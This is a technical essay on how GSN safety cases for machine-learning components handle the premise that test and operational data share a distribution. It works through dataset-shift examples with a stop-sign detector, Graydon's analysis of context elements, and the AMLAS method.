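# Distributional assumptions in GSN safety arguments for machine learning

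## Safety arguments in GSN and the premise that data stay the same

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. Developers write it for the people who decide whether the system may enter service, such as regulators and independent assessors. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators and standards bodies in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases. It adds that the argument in a safety case holds only while the conditions written into it are met.

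When part of the system comes from machine learning, much of the evidence consists of test results. Developers run the trained model on inputs whose correct labels they know and count the errors. A low count supports a claim about safe operation if inputs and their correct labels have the same distribution in operation as in the test data. This condition is the distributional premise, and it can be false even when every figure in the test report is correct.

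Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). An author could put the premise that the data distribution stays the same in several places in a GSN diagram, but only some of these places require the author to give evidence for it.

### Elements and links

Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by Stephen Toulmin's work on argumentation. Users in industry and universities later agreed on a common definition, Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). A volunteer group within the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains the standard. The second version is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), and the third is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021).

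The notation has six core elements. The examples below follow those in the 2018 standard.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which is true or false | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a goal to its sub-goals | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
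| Context | Information needed to interpret a claim or a step of reasoning | All identified system hazards |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | The rationale for a claim or a step of reasoning | A standard for this industry permits the approach |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A SupportedBy arrow, with a solid head, shows what supports a claim. It runs from a goal to a sub-goal, strategy or solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An InContextOf arrow, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification element.

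In the core notation, no SupportedBy arrow can start at an assumption or a context element, so an author cannot put evidence under either. For assumptions this is deliberate, because the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Version 3 of the GSN standard keeps that wording, and *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable model of the notation, reproduces it. An author who wants to make a claim but has not argued for it can instead use an undeveloped goal, which carries a hollow diamond to show readers where the argument stops.

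Version 3 added the assurance claim point to get around the restriction. The working group presents it in *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) as a small solid square that an author can place on either kind of arrow, or on a solution, context, assumption or justification element. The square points to a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting the marked arrow or element.

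A context or assumption attached to a goal also applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the author need not repeat it lower down. An assumption about the operating environment near the top of a large diagram therefore covers a test report many levels below, where a reader who looks only at the report will not see it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

The example diagram in the 2011 standard shows how much an argument can depend on one such element. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The claims below it concern individual hazards: one has been eliminated, a second has a probability under one in a million per year, and a third under one in a thousand. Formal verification and fault tree analysis supply the evidence. The argument also includes the assumption that all hazards have been identified. If the engineers overlooked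 a hazard, the system could be dangerous even if every claim about the listed hazards were true.

Authors usually start from an argument pattern, a reusable structure with blanks to fill in. The blanks are usually in curly brackets, as in "{Hazard H} has been sufficiently mitigated", and symbols mark the parts that an author may repeat, omit or choose between. Paterson and colleagues point out that reuse saves effort and spreads good practice, but can have dangerous results when someone applies an argument where it does not fit. A pattern's designer decides where the distributional premise goes, and everyone who fills in the blanks inherits that decision. Under Version 3 of the GSN standard, a pattern's diagram should come with a written definition. In the wording that Bueno Momčilović reproduces, the definition should state the pattern's underlying assumptions and list those that still need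 to be discharged after someone has applied it.

### One goal and one test report

The smallest possible argument about a learned component has one goal, "The detector meets its requirement", and one SupportedBy arrow from that goal to one solution, "Test report". Under the 2018 standard, an author who draws this arrow asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim.

To see what sufficiency would take, let x be an input, such as a camera frame, and y its correct label, such as "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting that input together with that label. Let e(x, y) be 1 if the detector gets the pair wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure rate is then the sum of the errors, each weighted by how often it comes up:

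failure rate = Σ P(x, y) · e(x, y)

The function e depends only on the detector, which is the same software in the test and on the road. The probabilities come from the world, or from whoever assembled the test set. Subtracting the failure rate in test from the failure rate in use gives

difference = Σ [P_use(x, y) − P_test(x, y)] · e(x, y)

and this is zero if the two joint distributions are the same. The distributional premise is thus enough to carry the test result over into use. It is more than the inference strictly needs, because two distributions may differ only among inputs that the detector handles equally well, or the changes may happen to cancel. But an author who relies on either of these possibilities has taken on a different premise, and one that also needs support.

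A finite test set adds a second source of error because it gives only an estimate of the failure rate under test conditions. Confidence intervals quantify this error. A larger sample from the same source narrows the intervals but does not correct for differences between that source and the road.

### Three ways for the premise to fail

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y∣x) = P(y) · P(x∣y)

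The first factoring describes how often each input occurs and which label is correct for it. The second describes how often each label occurs and what the inputs belonging to it look like. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the main kinds as changes in a single factor:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y∣x) stays the same. Some kinds of input become more or less common, but the correct label for a given input is what it was.
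- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x∣y) stays the same. Some labels become more or less common, but the inputs belonging to each label look as they did. Some writers, among them those of *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), call this prior probability shift.
- Concept shift: P(y∣x) changes because a different label is now correct for a given input.

Sources differ on exactly what the last term covers. *Shift Happens* reserves it for cases where P(x) or P(y) stays fixed, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows P(x) to change as well. The broader usage is more convenient for a safety argument, because a change in the labelling rule undermines the test result regardless of what else changes.

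These kinds of shift can overlap. If every frame clearly shows whether a stop sign is present, a change in how often signs appear leaves P(y∣x) unchanged at 0 or 1, so the label shift is also a covariate shift. If some frames are ambiguous, the same change alters P(y∣x) for those frames, even though the definition of a stop sign has not changed. This is still label shift, since P(y∣x) changes only because signs have become rarer or more common. In practice, moving from suburban roads to a city centre may change everything at once.

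The direction of causation is a rough guide to which kind of shift to expect. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, treats covariate shift as the natural assumption where the input causes the label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of borrowers, whose behaviour determines whether they turn out to be good or bad customers. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so label shift is the more natural model. Road signs are similar, because the sign produces the pixels. But fog changes the pixels whether or not a sign is there, so a sign detector can face both kinds of shift.

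### Fog

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the limit of 5%, which follows one of the stop-sign requirements of Paterson and colleagues. Suppose that a detector may miss the sign in at most 5% of the frames that contain one. It misses 20% in fog and 2% in clear weather. If a share f of those frames is foggy, the overall miss rate is

0.20 · f + 0.02 · (1 − f) = 0.02 + 0.18 · f

The developers test the detector on data with 10% foggy frames and measure a miss rate of 3.8%, so it passes. The operator then runs the vehicles in a region where 40% of the frames are foggy, and the miss rate is 9.2%, nearly twice the limit. The detector performs as well in fog as it did in the test, but foggy frames are four times as common. The miss rate exceeds the limit when more than one frame in six, about 17%, is foggy.

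This is covariate shift. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so P(y∣x) has not changed. It is also what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls sub-population shift, in which the data come from a mixture of groups and only the groups' proportions change. That makes it a mild case. The calculation assumes that fog on the road is like fog in the test. If the fog on the road is thicker, the 20% no longer holds either, and the formula no longer gives the right answer.

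Fog is a realistic example. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) name fog and heavy rain as conditions they expect to cause misread road signs. Citing earlier research, they also note that a model can become less accurate when its inputs shift, yet remain just as confident. An operator who watches only the detector's confidence might therefore miss the drop in accuracy.

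A reader cannot tell from the figure of 3.8% alone what will happen in another climate. If the developers report the rates for fog and clear weather separately, the reader can work out the result for any share of fog. The reader must still get that share from the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use, which no test of the detector provides.

### How often signs appear

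In a second invented example, a detector finds the sign in 96% of the frames that contain one and reports a sign in 0.8% of the frames that do not. Both figures are within the limits that Paterson and colleagues set for their stop-sign detector, whose false detections must stay under 1% per frame. The designers of the braking software, however, want to know what fraction of the detector's reports are false alarms.

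Take 10,000 frames. If half contain a sign, the detector finds 4,800 of the 5,000 signs and raises 40 false alarms on the other 5,000 frames. About 0.8% of its detections are false. If only 1% of the frames contain a sign, it finds 96 of 100 and raises about 79 false alarms on the remaining 9,900. Now about 45% of its detections are false. With π for the share of frames that contain a sign, the general formula is

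false share of detections = 0.008 · (1 − π) / [0.96 · π + 0.008 · (1 − π)]

This is label shift, because frames with and without a sign each look as they did in the test, but their proportions have changed. A test set in which half the frames contain a sign is plausible, since Paterson and colleagues describe perfectly balanced data, with the same number of samples for every class of interest, as the ideal. They add that in practice the samples of most interest for safety are often harder to obtain. Balancing the test set in this way creates label shift when the system is used on roads where signs are rare.

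Whether the shift breaks a safety argument depends on the quantity in the goal. The 96% and the 0.8% are each rates within one class of frame, so they stay the same when the mix of classes changes. On the road, the share of detections that are false rises, yet overall accuracy improves. The detector gets 2.4% of frames wrong in the balanced test and only about 0.8% wrong on the road, because most frames there are empty and it does well on empty frames. An author who argued from overall accuracy could therefore report an improvement in use while nearly half of the detections were false. A vehicle that acted on those false detections would stop without cause, which Paterson and colleagues list as a hazard because it can lead to rear-end collisions.

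### A changed rule

A change in the law could cause concept shift. The test set might include frames of road workers holding up stop boards. If the law does not require automated vehicles to obey these boards, the annotators label the frames "no stop sign", and the detector scores well by ignoring the boards. If the law later requires vehicles to obey them, the correct label for those frames becomes "stop sign" and the detector is wrong on every one, even though the boards look the same and appear as often as before.

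Engineers can sometimes spot covariate shift by comparing unlabelled frames from the road with frames from the test, but here the two sets match, so they need new labels to see the problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* describes concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and concludes that the model needs further training. The same mismatch can exist from the first day of operation, without any change in the law, if the annotators used a different definition of a stop sign from the one the vehicle needs.

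### Four places for the premise

After these examples, an author will want to address the premise in the argument with one goal and one test report. GSN allows four outcomes.

The author can make the premise a supported goal. The top claim, "The detector meets its requirement in operation", then rests on two sub-goals. The test report supports the first, "The detector missed 3.8% of signs in test set T". The second is the premise, "Frames in operation have the same distribution as frames in T". It needs its own solution, perhaps weather records for the region and a count of signs in footage from its roads. That evidence may be weak, but a reviewer can find it and judge it. A claim in a confidence argument also counts as a supported goal if evidence supports it, but an undeveloped goal does not.

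The author can state the premise that data stay the same in an assumption element, where a reviewer can see it and reject it. The author does not have to give evidence for the assumption, and it applies to everything in the argument below the point where it is attached.

The third possibility is a context element. *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021) treats this as either a claim taken as an axiom or a reference to a document, though GSN users disagree about whether context should make claims at all. An author might therefore write "The test data represent operation" or cite a description of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to operate. The citation identifies those conditions but leaves the reader to infer that the test data match them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against using context for information meant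 to support a claim, which belongs in a solution, or for a bare statement such as "System X has no common-mode failures", which would be better as an assumption.

Finally, the argument may not state the premise at all. The goal is linked directly to the test report, and the inference between them assumes the premise. For such gaps, the working group recommends that a reviewer ask whether the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true. It gives the example of a driver doing 80 miles per hour, who must be breaking the speed limit unless the road is private. The private road is a defeater, a reason to doubt the inference but not the speed reading. A region with 40% fog is also a defeater for the stop-sign argument, because the detector fails its requirement on the road there even though it did miss 3.8% of signs in the test, as reported.

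## Whether a context element makes a claim: the insulin pump argument

A context element can hold the premise that operating conditions match the test data only if context elements make claims. GSN users have disagreed about whether they do, and one detailed discussion concerns an argument for a hypothetical insulin pump. The pump contains no machine learning, but its argument depends on who uses the pump and where, much as the stop-sign argument depends on how often there is fog.

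### The pump and its four context elements

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses the insulin pump as its worked example. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A strategy, "Argument over credible hazards", connects it to five goals, each claiming that one risk is adequately mitigated: hypoglycaemia (too little sugar in the blood), hyperglycaemia (too much), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

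The top goal has three context elements, which hold the pump's design documentation, definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use", and details of diabetic patient types and usage environments. A fourth context element, attached to the strategy, holds the list of credible hazards.

Any of the four elements can cause the top goal to fail. If the list omits a hazard, the pump may be dangerous even though all five goals below are true. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that use outside the expected environments might invalidate the safety claim, for example if a hospital uses the device in an unplanned way. However, the diagram shows no evidence supporting any of these elements.

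### The confidence argument

The evidence is supposed to go into a second argument. Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety cases mix direct arguments that a risk is under control with anything else that might raise a reader's confidence. This makes them long and rambling, and their gaps are hard to see. Hawkins and colleagues propose an "assured safety argument", which confines the safety argument to hazards and their mitigation and moves the rest to a confidence argument.

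They require every goal in the safety argument to be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and they allow test reports and other products of development only in solution or context elements. Under this rule, "Frames in operation have the same distribution as frames in the test set" could not be a goal in the safety argument for a stop-sign detector, because it is about frames, not the detector. It would have to go in the confidence argument.

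Assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. In the 2011 version, they are squares placed only on arrows, and each marks one of three kinds of assertion. A square between a goal and its sub-goals marks the assertion that the sub-goals are enough to establish the goal. On an arrow to a solution, the assertion is that the evidence is sufficient. On an arrow to a context element, it is that the context is appropriate for everything it applies to. The author then writes a part of the confidence argument for each square.

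For a context element, that piece has to establish that the document is appropriate to the system and its application, and that it is trustworthy, which Hawkins and colleagues explain as freedom from flaws. The author needs sufficient confidence that the hazard list is complete and correct, and that the details of the patient types and usage environments are accurately documented.

At each claim point, the author gives grounds for believing the assertion, shows that the assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence) have been identified, and argues that the remaining deficits are acceptable. A deficit is acceptable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if a wrong assertion would have little effect on the rest of the argument.

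The paper works through only one claim point on a context element, the one for the design documentation. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the file. The paper argues that there are no field reports of such faults and that testing the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. Another deficit is that patients might alter their pumps, so that the pumps in use no longer match the documentation. The paper argues that patients are generally considered responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect it.

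The tampering example is the closest to the distributional premise because it concerns a difference between the thing described and the thing in use. An absence of reports is weak evidence if nobody has looked, but the built-in checks would work whether or not anyone had reported a problem. The authors offer no comparable reasoning about patient types and usage environments. They also concede that writing a confidence argument for every assertion may be impractical in a large safety case, and advise prioritizing the parts that do most to reduce risk.

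An author who cannot find the evidence can reduce the deficit in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues list four: change the design, add independent evidence to the safety argument, strengthen the confidence argument, or restrict the conditions of use. An operator who grounds the vehicles in fog takes the last option, limiting use to the conditions the tests covered.

### Three readings of the same element

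Patrick Graydon, one of the four authors of the 2011 paper, later concluded that its treatment of context conflicted with the GSN standard. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, starts from the control-system diagram in the first version of the standard, where a context element reads "Control System Definition". He finds three things that an author might mean by attaching it:

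- A claim: the system in operation matches the definition. Somebody has to check this, because a false premise undermines the conclusion.
- An identification: this is the system that the argument is about. Such a clarification is neither true nor false.
- A pointer: readers can find details of the system in this document. The effect on the argument is indeterminate, because a reader could look up anything.

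He adds a fourth possibility, which came out of a discussion with Tim Kelly, whose 1998 doctoral thesis was among the first specifications of GSN. The goals lower down might inherit the reader's understanding of "control system" rather than the document itself.

Graydon rejects the claim reading of the standard. Version 1 already warned against using context to support a claim, and a statement that the real system matches its definition would do that. He finds examples of the two remaining readings, identification and pointer. A context element in Kelly's thesis defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of one in a million per flight hour, which identifies what a word means. The example diagram also has a context element called "Operating Role and Context". The goal it is attached to does not mention an operating role, so the element has no term to define, and Graydon thinks it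 fits the pointer reading better. This element is the closest in the diagram to a description of where the system will run, and on his analysis its effect on the argument is indeterminate.

The 2011 method, by contrast, requires context elements to make claims. As Graydon reconstructs it, an author who attaches a context element makes two claims. "Acceptable instantiation" means that the document is the kind of thing its name implies, such as a hazard list for this pump and not another. "Fitness for role" means that it has every property that the argument beneath it needs. His evidence is that the pump argument's step from five mitigated risks to a safe pump works only if the five are all the credible hazards. No goal or justification claims this, so the hazard list, a context element, must be making the claim. The overall confidence argument of 2011 also contains a goal that all asserted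 context is "true", which would make no sense for a definition or a pointer.

The two accounts are incompatible because the 2011 method uses context for what the standard tells authors to keep out of it.

### Two reviewers and one unchecked list

Graydon illustrates the danger by imagining a safety case large enough for several people to review in parts. Reviewer A thinks a context element citing a hazard list explains the term "hazard list", and so sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, working on a lower part of the argument that inherits the element, thinks it claims that the list is complete and assumes that A has checked this. Neither reviewer checks whether the list is complete, so the system may enter service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

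In his other example, reviewer C takes the element on operating role and context as setting the scope of the argument. A stakeholder, D, reads the same element as a statement of what the operating context is. D assumes the review has confirmed that the system will be used in this way, but C may have seen no need to confirm it. A distributional premise could get through a review unchecked in the same way. If the document gives fog as present in 10% of the frames that contain a sign, C would take the figure as a condition on the argument, while D would take it as a fact about the region.

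Both cases are thought experiments, and Graydon reports no accident or actual review in which this happened. But neither case requires anyone to be careless, because A and B each follow a published account of the notation.

### Context as definition

Graydon's remedy is to restrict context elements to explicating terms. Each must have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is what it stands for, with a reference to a document where that helps. Readers should then understand the argument as if Y had replaced X in the element that carries the explication and in everything in the same module that supports that element. An author may not explicate a term twice for the same element or use a term in its own explication. Authors should make explicated terms visually distinct, for instance with italics, and avoid terms whose ordinary meaning would mislead.

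Any premise must then go into a goal, a justification, or an away goal, which is a GSN element that repeats a goal from another module. Graydon rewrites the pump argument to show the result. "Insulin pump" becomes the device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" becomes use according to the user's guide, to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. "Identified credible hazards" becomes the hazards listed in the hazard log.

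He also inserts a goal, G2, that all credible hazards are adequately managed. This separates the routine work of going through the hazards one by one from the inference that the pump is safe if they are managed. G2 is supported by the five goals for the individual risks and a new goal, G8, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards". In the 2011 argument, this premise was part of the meaning of a context element and its support was at a claim point, but now it is a claim in the main argument, where a reviewer would look for support.

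G8 could instead be a justification or an away goal attached as one. This would separate the claim about the log from the claims about individual hazards, but Graydon objects that both alternatives also apply to the argument below, which complicates changes and review. The objection does not hold for justifications under Version 3 of the standard, where they apply only to the element they are attached to. More seriously, a justification is a statement of rationale, with no SupportedBy arrow to evidence, so the goal is the better choice for a premise that could be false.

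The patient types and usage environments, by contrast, have no element of their own in the revised argument. The explication of "routine use" now limits the scope instead. The top goal now means, roughly, that the pump is safe for people who follow the guide to treat the listed conditions. No goal claims that patients will do so. This is consistent with Graydon's rule, because the narrower conclusion does not need such a claim. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the pump onto the market still needs to know how people will use it, and this argument does not provide that information.

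The confidence argument also changes, because a definition can be clear or vague but not true or false. The safety argument's author no longer argues that the context is true, but argues for confidence in the claims, inferences and evidence that use the defined terms. Where a context element had recorded the origin of some evidence, Graydon would put a claim point on the solution and argue there how the origin affects confidence. His example is a fault tree built on another failure analysis. A note that a test set came from dry suburban roads would also belong at a claim point on the solution.

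Graydon concedes that his rule has drawbacks. A hazard log may serve in one argument as a list of hazards, a source on their severity and a sign of the project's progress. Under the old practice, one context element could cover all three uses. Under his rule, the argument's writer may have to reword goals to include the defined term or attach several context elements. He thinks the added clarity justifies the extra text. Reviewers must also look for terms with more than one meaning and check that the explications exclude the wrong ones. The rule also fails if people do not adopt it. Graydon looked for uses of context that his rule would leave without a substitute and found none, but he admits that very few published examples exist.

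### What later editions adopted

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adopted the claim points but not the rule that context should only define terms. According to the group, work on the standard stalled in 2014, the year of Graydon's paper, and Version 2, published in 2018, contained clarifications and minor corrections. The group's summary of the changes in Version 3 includes claim points and the pump diagram, but not the rule.

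Version 3 gives some support to all three of Graydon's readings. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes context as defining or constraining the scope of a claim, which suggests identification. It allows a context element to be a bare reference to an artefact, which suggests a pointer. It also says that nothing below a context element may contradict it, because a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure". It still keeps its guidance on erroneous use of context.

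In the same edition, the working group gives a more direct instruction for premises about operation. It says that assumptions record assertions that a strategy depends on, whether about the system, its operating context, its users or its environment. An author who follows this guidance will put the distributional premise in an assumption, which needs no evidence unless the author also adds a claim point.

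Version 3 also refines the pump example by giving each context element, including the patient types and usage environments, two claim points. The one on the arrow concerns whether the document is appropriate, and the one on the element concerns whether it is trustworthy. The confidence argument printed with the diagram still concerns the design documentation and mentions the word processor and the tampering patients.

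In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose a new use for claim points. Their "operational claim points" would connect a safety argument made at design time to a separate argument about safety in operation.

### How software stores the elements

Tools that exchange safety arguments need a fixed definition of a context element. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common data model for arguments in different notations. In SACM, every claim has a label for its status, such as "asserted", "needs support", "assumed" or "axiomatic". SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives the following translation.

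| GSN element | SACM equivalent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim, "asserted" |
| Undeveloped goal | Claim, "needs support" |
| Assumption | Claim, "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim, "axiomatic" |
| Context that explains something | Claim, "axiomatic" |
| Context that refers to a document | Artefact reference |
| Solution | Artefact reference |

A context element written as a sentence is therefore a claim in SACM, and one written as a title is a reference. If an author writes the distributional premise "The test data represent operation" in an assumption element, the software should label it "assumed", meaning it is taken for granted. If the author moves the same sentence to a context element, it becomes "axiomatic", meaning it is treated as true without argument, even though nobody has added any evidence.

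The translation code attached to the document does not quite match its text, so copying the code would give a different result from following the text. The code labels assumptions "assumed" and justifications "axiomatic", but for explanatory context it creates a claim and sets no label.

SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), written for Version 2 of the standard, handles the labels differently. While an argument remains in GSN form, every goal, assumption and justification has the label "asserted", and a tool must apply the appropriate label when it converts the argument to SACM. The specification does not include the rules for this conversion. Its examples of the two kinds of context are "The contractors for this project are BTR construction", an axiomatic claim, and "System design description (Ref Y)", an artefact reference. The two documents agree that some context elements make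 claims. This contradicts Graydon's rule and is hard to reconcile with the standard's own warning against using context to support a claim.

### "Description of the operational environment"

Suppose the goal "The detector meets its requirement in operation" in the stop-sign argument has a context element that reads "Description of the operational environment". The phrase is a title, so in SACM it would be an artefact reference and contain no claim. A human reader can still interpret it in any of Graydon's three ways.

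Suppose first that the description gives frequencies, such as the share of foggy frames. Call the distribution it describes P_doc. The difference between the failure rate in use and the failure rate in test then splits into two parts:

difference = Σ [P_use(x, y) − P_doc(x, y)] · e(x, y) + Σ [P_doc(x, y) − P_test(x, y)] · e(x, y)

The first sum is zero if operation matches the description, and the second is zero if the test data match it. An argument that uses the description to connect the test data to operation needs both conditions to hold.

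On the claim reading, the author asserts that operation matches the description. This covers the first sum but not the second. In the fog example, the miss rate rose from 3.8% in the test to 9.2% on the road. If the description correctly gives 40% fog, the context element is true, and the whole error of 5.4 percentage points comes from the second sum. A reviewer who checked the description against weather records would find nothing wrong. Only the broad version of the claim reading, which requires the document to be fit for every role the argument gives it, could be stretched to cover the test data. The author would then have asserted the full distributional premise without writing it down.

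On the identification reading, the goal means that the detector meets its requirement in the environment described, whatever the real environment is like. If the environment is described as having 10% fog, the test result can support this goal, and the region with 40% fog is outside the goal's scope. Whoever decides where the vehicles run is now responsible for the first sum. The second is still a premise of the step from the test report to the goal, but it does not appear in the context element.

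On the pointer reading, the author has asserted nothing about either sum.

Many descriptions give no frequencies. If the document lists "clear weather, rain and fog", a region with 10% fog and a region with 40% fog both match it. Even if the list is read as a claim, the claim is only that the vehicles will meet no other conditions. That rules out snow, but a reader still can't tell whether the miss rate will be 3.8% or 9.2%.

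Under Graydon's rule, the author would define the term in a context element and argue for the rest. The context element would read "Operational environment: the conditions and frequencies given in {document}". Two goals would state the premise. Weather records and road footage would support the first, "Frames in operation occur with the frequencies given in {document}", and a count of the test frames would support the second, "Test set T has the frequencies given in {document}". A third goal would have to claim that foggy frames in the test set look like foggy frames on the road, because matching proportions do not guarantee it. Under the 2011 method, these goals would instead go in the confidence argument, attached to a claim point on the arrow to the test report.

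## The AMLAS argument for a stop-sign detector

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building a learned component and its safety case together. The top goal of its safety argument has a context element that reads "{Description of operational environment}", so it is unclear from the start what this element claims.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first published the full method in 2021, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues revises it and follows a stop-sign detector through six stages, each with its own GSN pattern.

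| Stage | Top claim of the pattern | Element closest to the distributional premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | G1.1: the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment | C1.1: description of the operational environment |
| 2. Requirements | G2.1: development of the model satisfies those requirements | C2.3: the data |
| 3. Data | G3.1: the data are sufficient | G3.4: the data meet the relevance requirements |
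| 4. Learning | G4.1: development of the model is sufficient | C4.3: internal test data |
| 5. Verification | G5.1: the model meets each machine-learning requirement | G5.9: the test data are sufficient in the operating context |
| 6. Deployment | G6.1: the deployed component meets its safety requirements | C6.1, C6.3, C6.5: deployment assumptions log |

AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train offline on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Developers of these systems have less control over the data, because the reward they choose influences which situations the system explores.

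### The environment description and the only assumption

In the example, a camera feeds video to an object detector, which draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. Other software tracks the objects and decides when to brake. Paterson and colleagues give the detector three safety requirements:

- SR1: it detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres of the sign.
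- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it locates stop signs to within 1.2 metres.

Goal G1.1 claims that the detector meets these requirements "in the defined environment", and C1.1 cites the document that defines it. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description is particularly hard to write for open roads. They want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to develop it together, since a wrong assumption would invalidate the safety case. They add that a confidence argument for each context element may be appropriate, but leave these arguments out of the pattern to keep it clear. A safety-case author can therefore complete the diagram without giving evidence that the description matches the roads.

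The scoping pattern also contains A1.1, the only assumption element in the six patterns. Here the author assumes that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component, and assumes nothing about data. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues say that the argument and evidence for this assumption should come from the safety case for the whole system.

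Part of the distributional premise is nevertheless hidden under A1.1, because a figure such as 95% depends on how many stop signs the designers expect the vehicle to meet. As Paterson and colleagues describe it, the designers decide how many signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then consider how many it will meet in that distance. Suppose they allow one miss and expect 50 signs (both figures are invented). The probability of missing each sign can then be at most 2%. In a city with 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a vehicle that just meets this limit misses four on average. Its performance on each sign is unchanged, but the designers' forecast of how many signs it would meet was wrong.

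### Average precision and how often signs appear

Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into requirements on the model. Paterson and colleagues cover all three with a single metric, mean average precision, which their requirement MLR1 sets at 0.90 or higher for stop signs.

A detector gives each reported sign a confidence score, and its developers choose the score above which a report counts. Lowering this threshold raises recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. It usually lowers precision, the share of reports that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

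average precision = ∫₀¹ precision(r) dr

Mean average precision averages this figure over the object classes, so the two are the same when stop signs are the only class. A reported sign counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Paterson and colleagues describe the metric as a weighted assessment of the three safety requirements, so it can hide a failure to meet one of them. A detector that never reports a false sign but never finds 10% of the real ones, whatever the threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. This satisfies MLR1, yet the detector misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. However, they require developers to show that the chosen limit ensures SR1, SR2 and SR3 are met, and goal G2.3 is the claim that the translation is valid.

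The translation also brings in a new dependence on label frequency. Let s be the average number of stop signs per frame and λ(r) the number of false reports per frame when the recall is r. Then

precision(r) = s · r / [s · r + λ(r)]

Suppose that a detector can find every sign, and that its false reports rise in proportion to recall, up to 0.8 per 100 frames. Its precision is then the same at every recall, and its average precision is s / (s + 0.008), where s is the number of signs per frame. This is 0.98 on test data with one sign in every two frames, but 0.56 on a road with one sign in every 100 frames. This difference does not affect SR1 or SR2, but the detector meets MLR1 only where there are at least 7.2 signs per 100 frames. A reader can therefore infer little about operation from a score of 0.90 or more without knowing how common signs were in the test.

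A second requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 to a table of conditions with four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, giving up to 1,728 combinations. The table gives no frequencies, so it defines a range of conditions but not a distribution over them.

### German roads, another camera and synthetic rain

Stage 3 comes closest to stating the premise as a claim. Goal G3.4 reads "The generated ML data meets the relevance data requirements", and Paterson and colleagues define relevance as the extent to which the data represent the operating environment and the system's architecture. The pattern supports the goal with a solution, "{Data relevance validation results}". The goal is part of a confidence argument, because the whole data pattern is attached to an assurance claim point on context element C2.3.

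The strength of the claim in G3.4 depends on the relevance requirements that the author writes. The example has two. DR1 requires images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera, and DR2 requires every sign in the images to be one found on UK roads. Neither covers weather, traffic or how often anything occurs. G3.4 could therefore be true even if fog appeared in 10% of the images in the data but 40% of those the camera captures on the road.

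The evidence for DR1 is that the developers used a different camera with "comparable" performance and identical resolution. Even at the same resolution, differences in lens, exposure and mounting height can change what a sign looks like at 80 metres. Filming the same signs with both cameras and comparing the detector's errors would test this directly. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues accepted data from a system close to the intended one if developers recorded and justified the compromise. Describing the camera as "comparable" records the compromise but, without measurements, does little to justify it.

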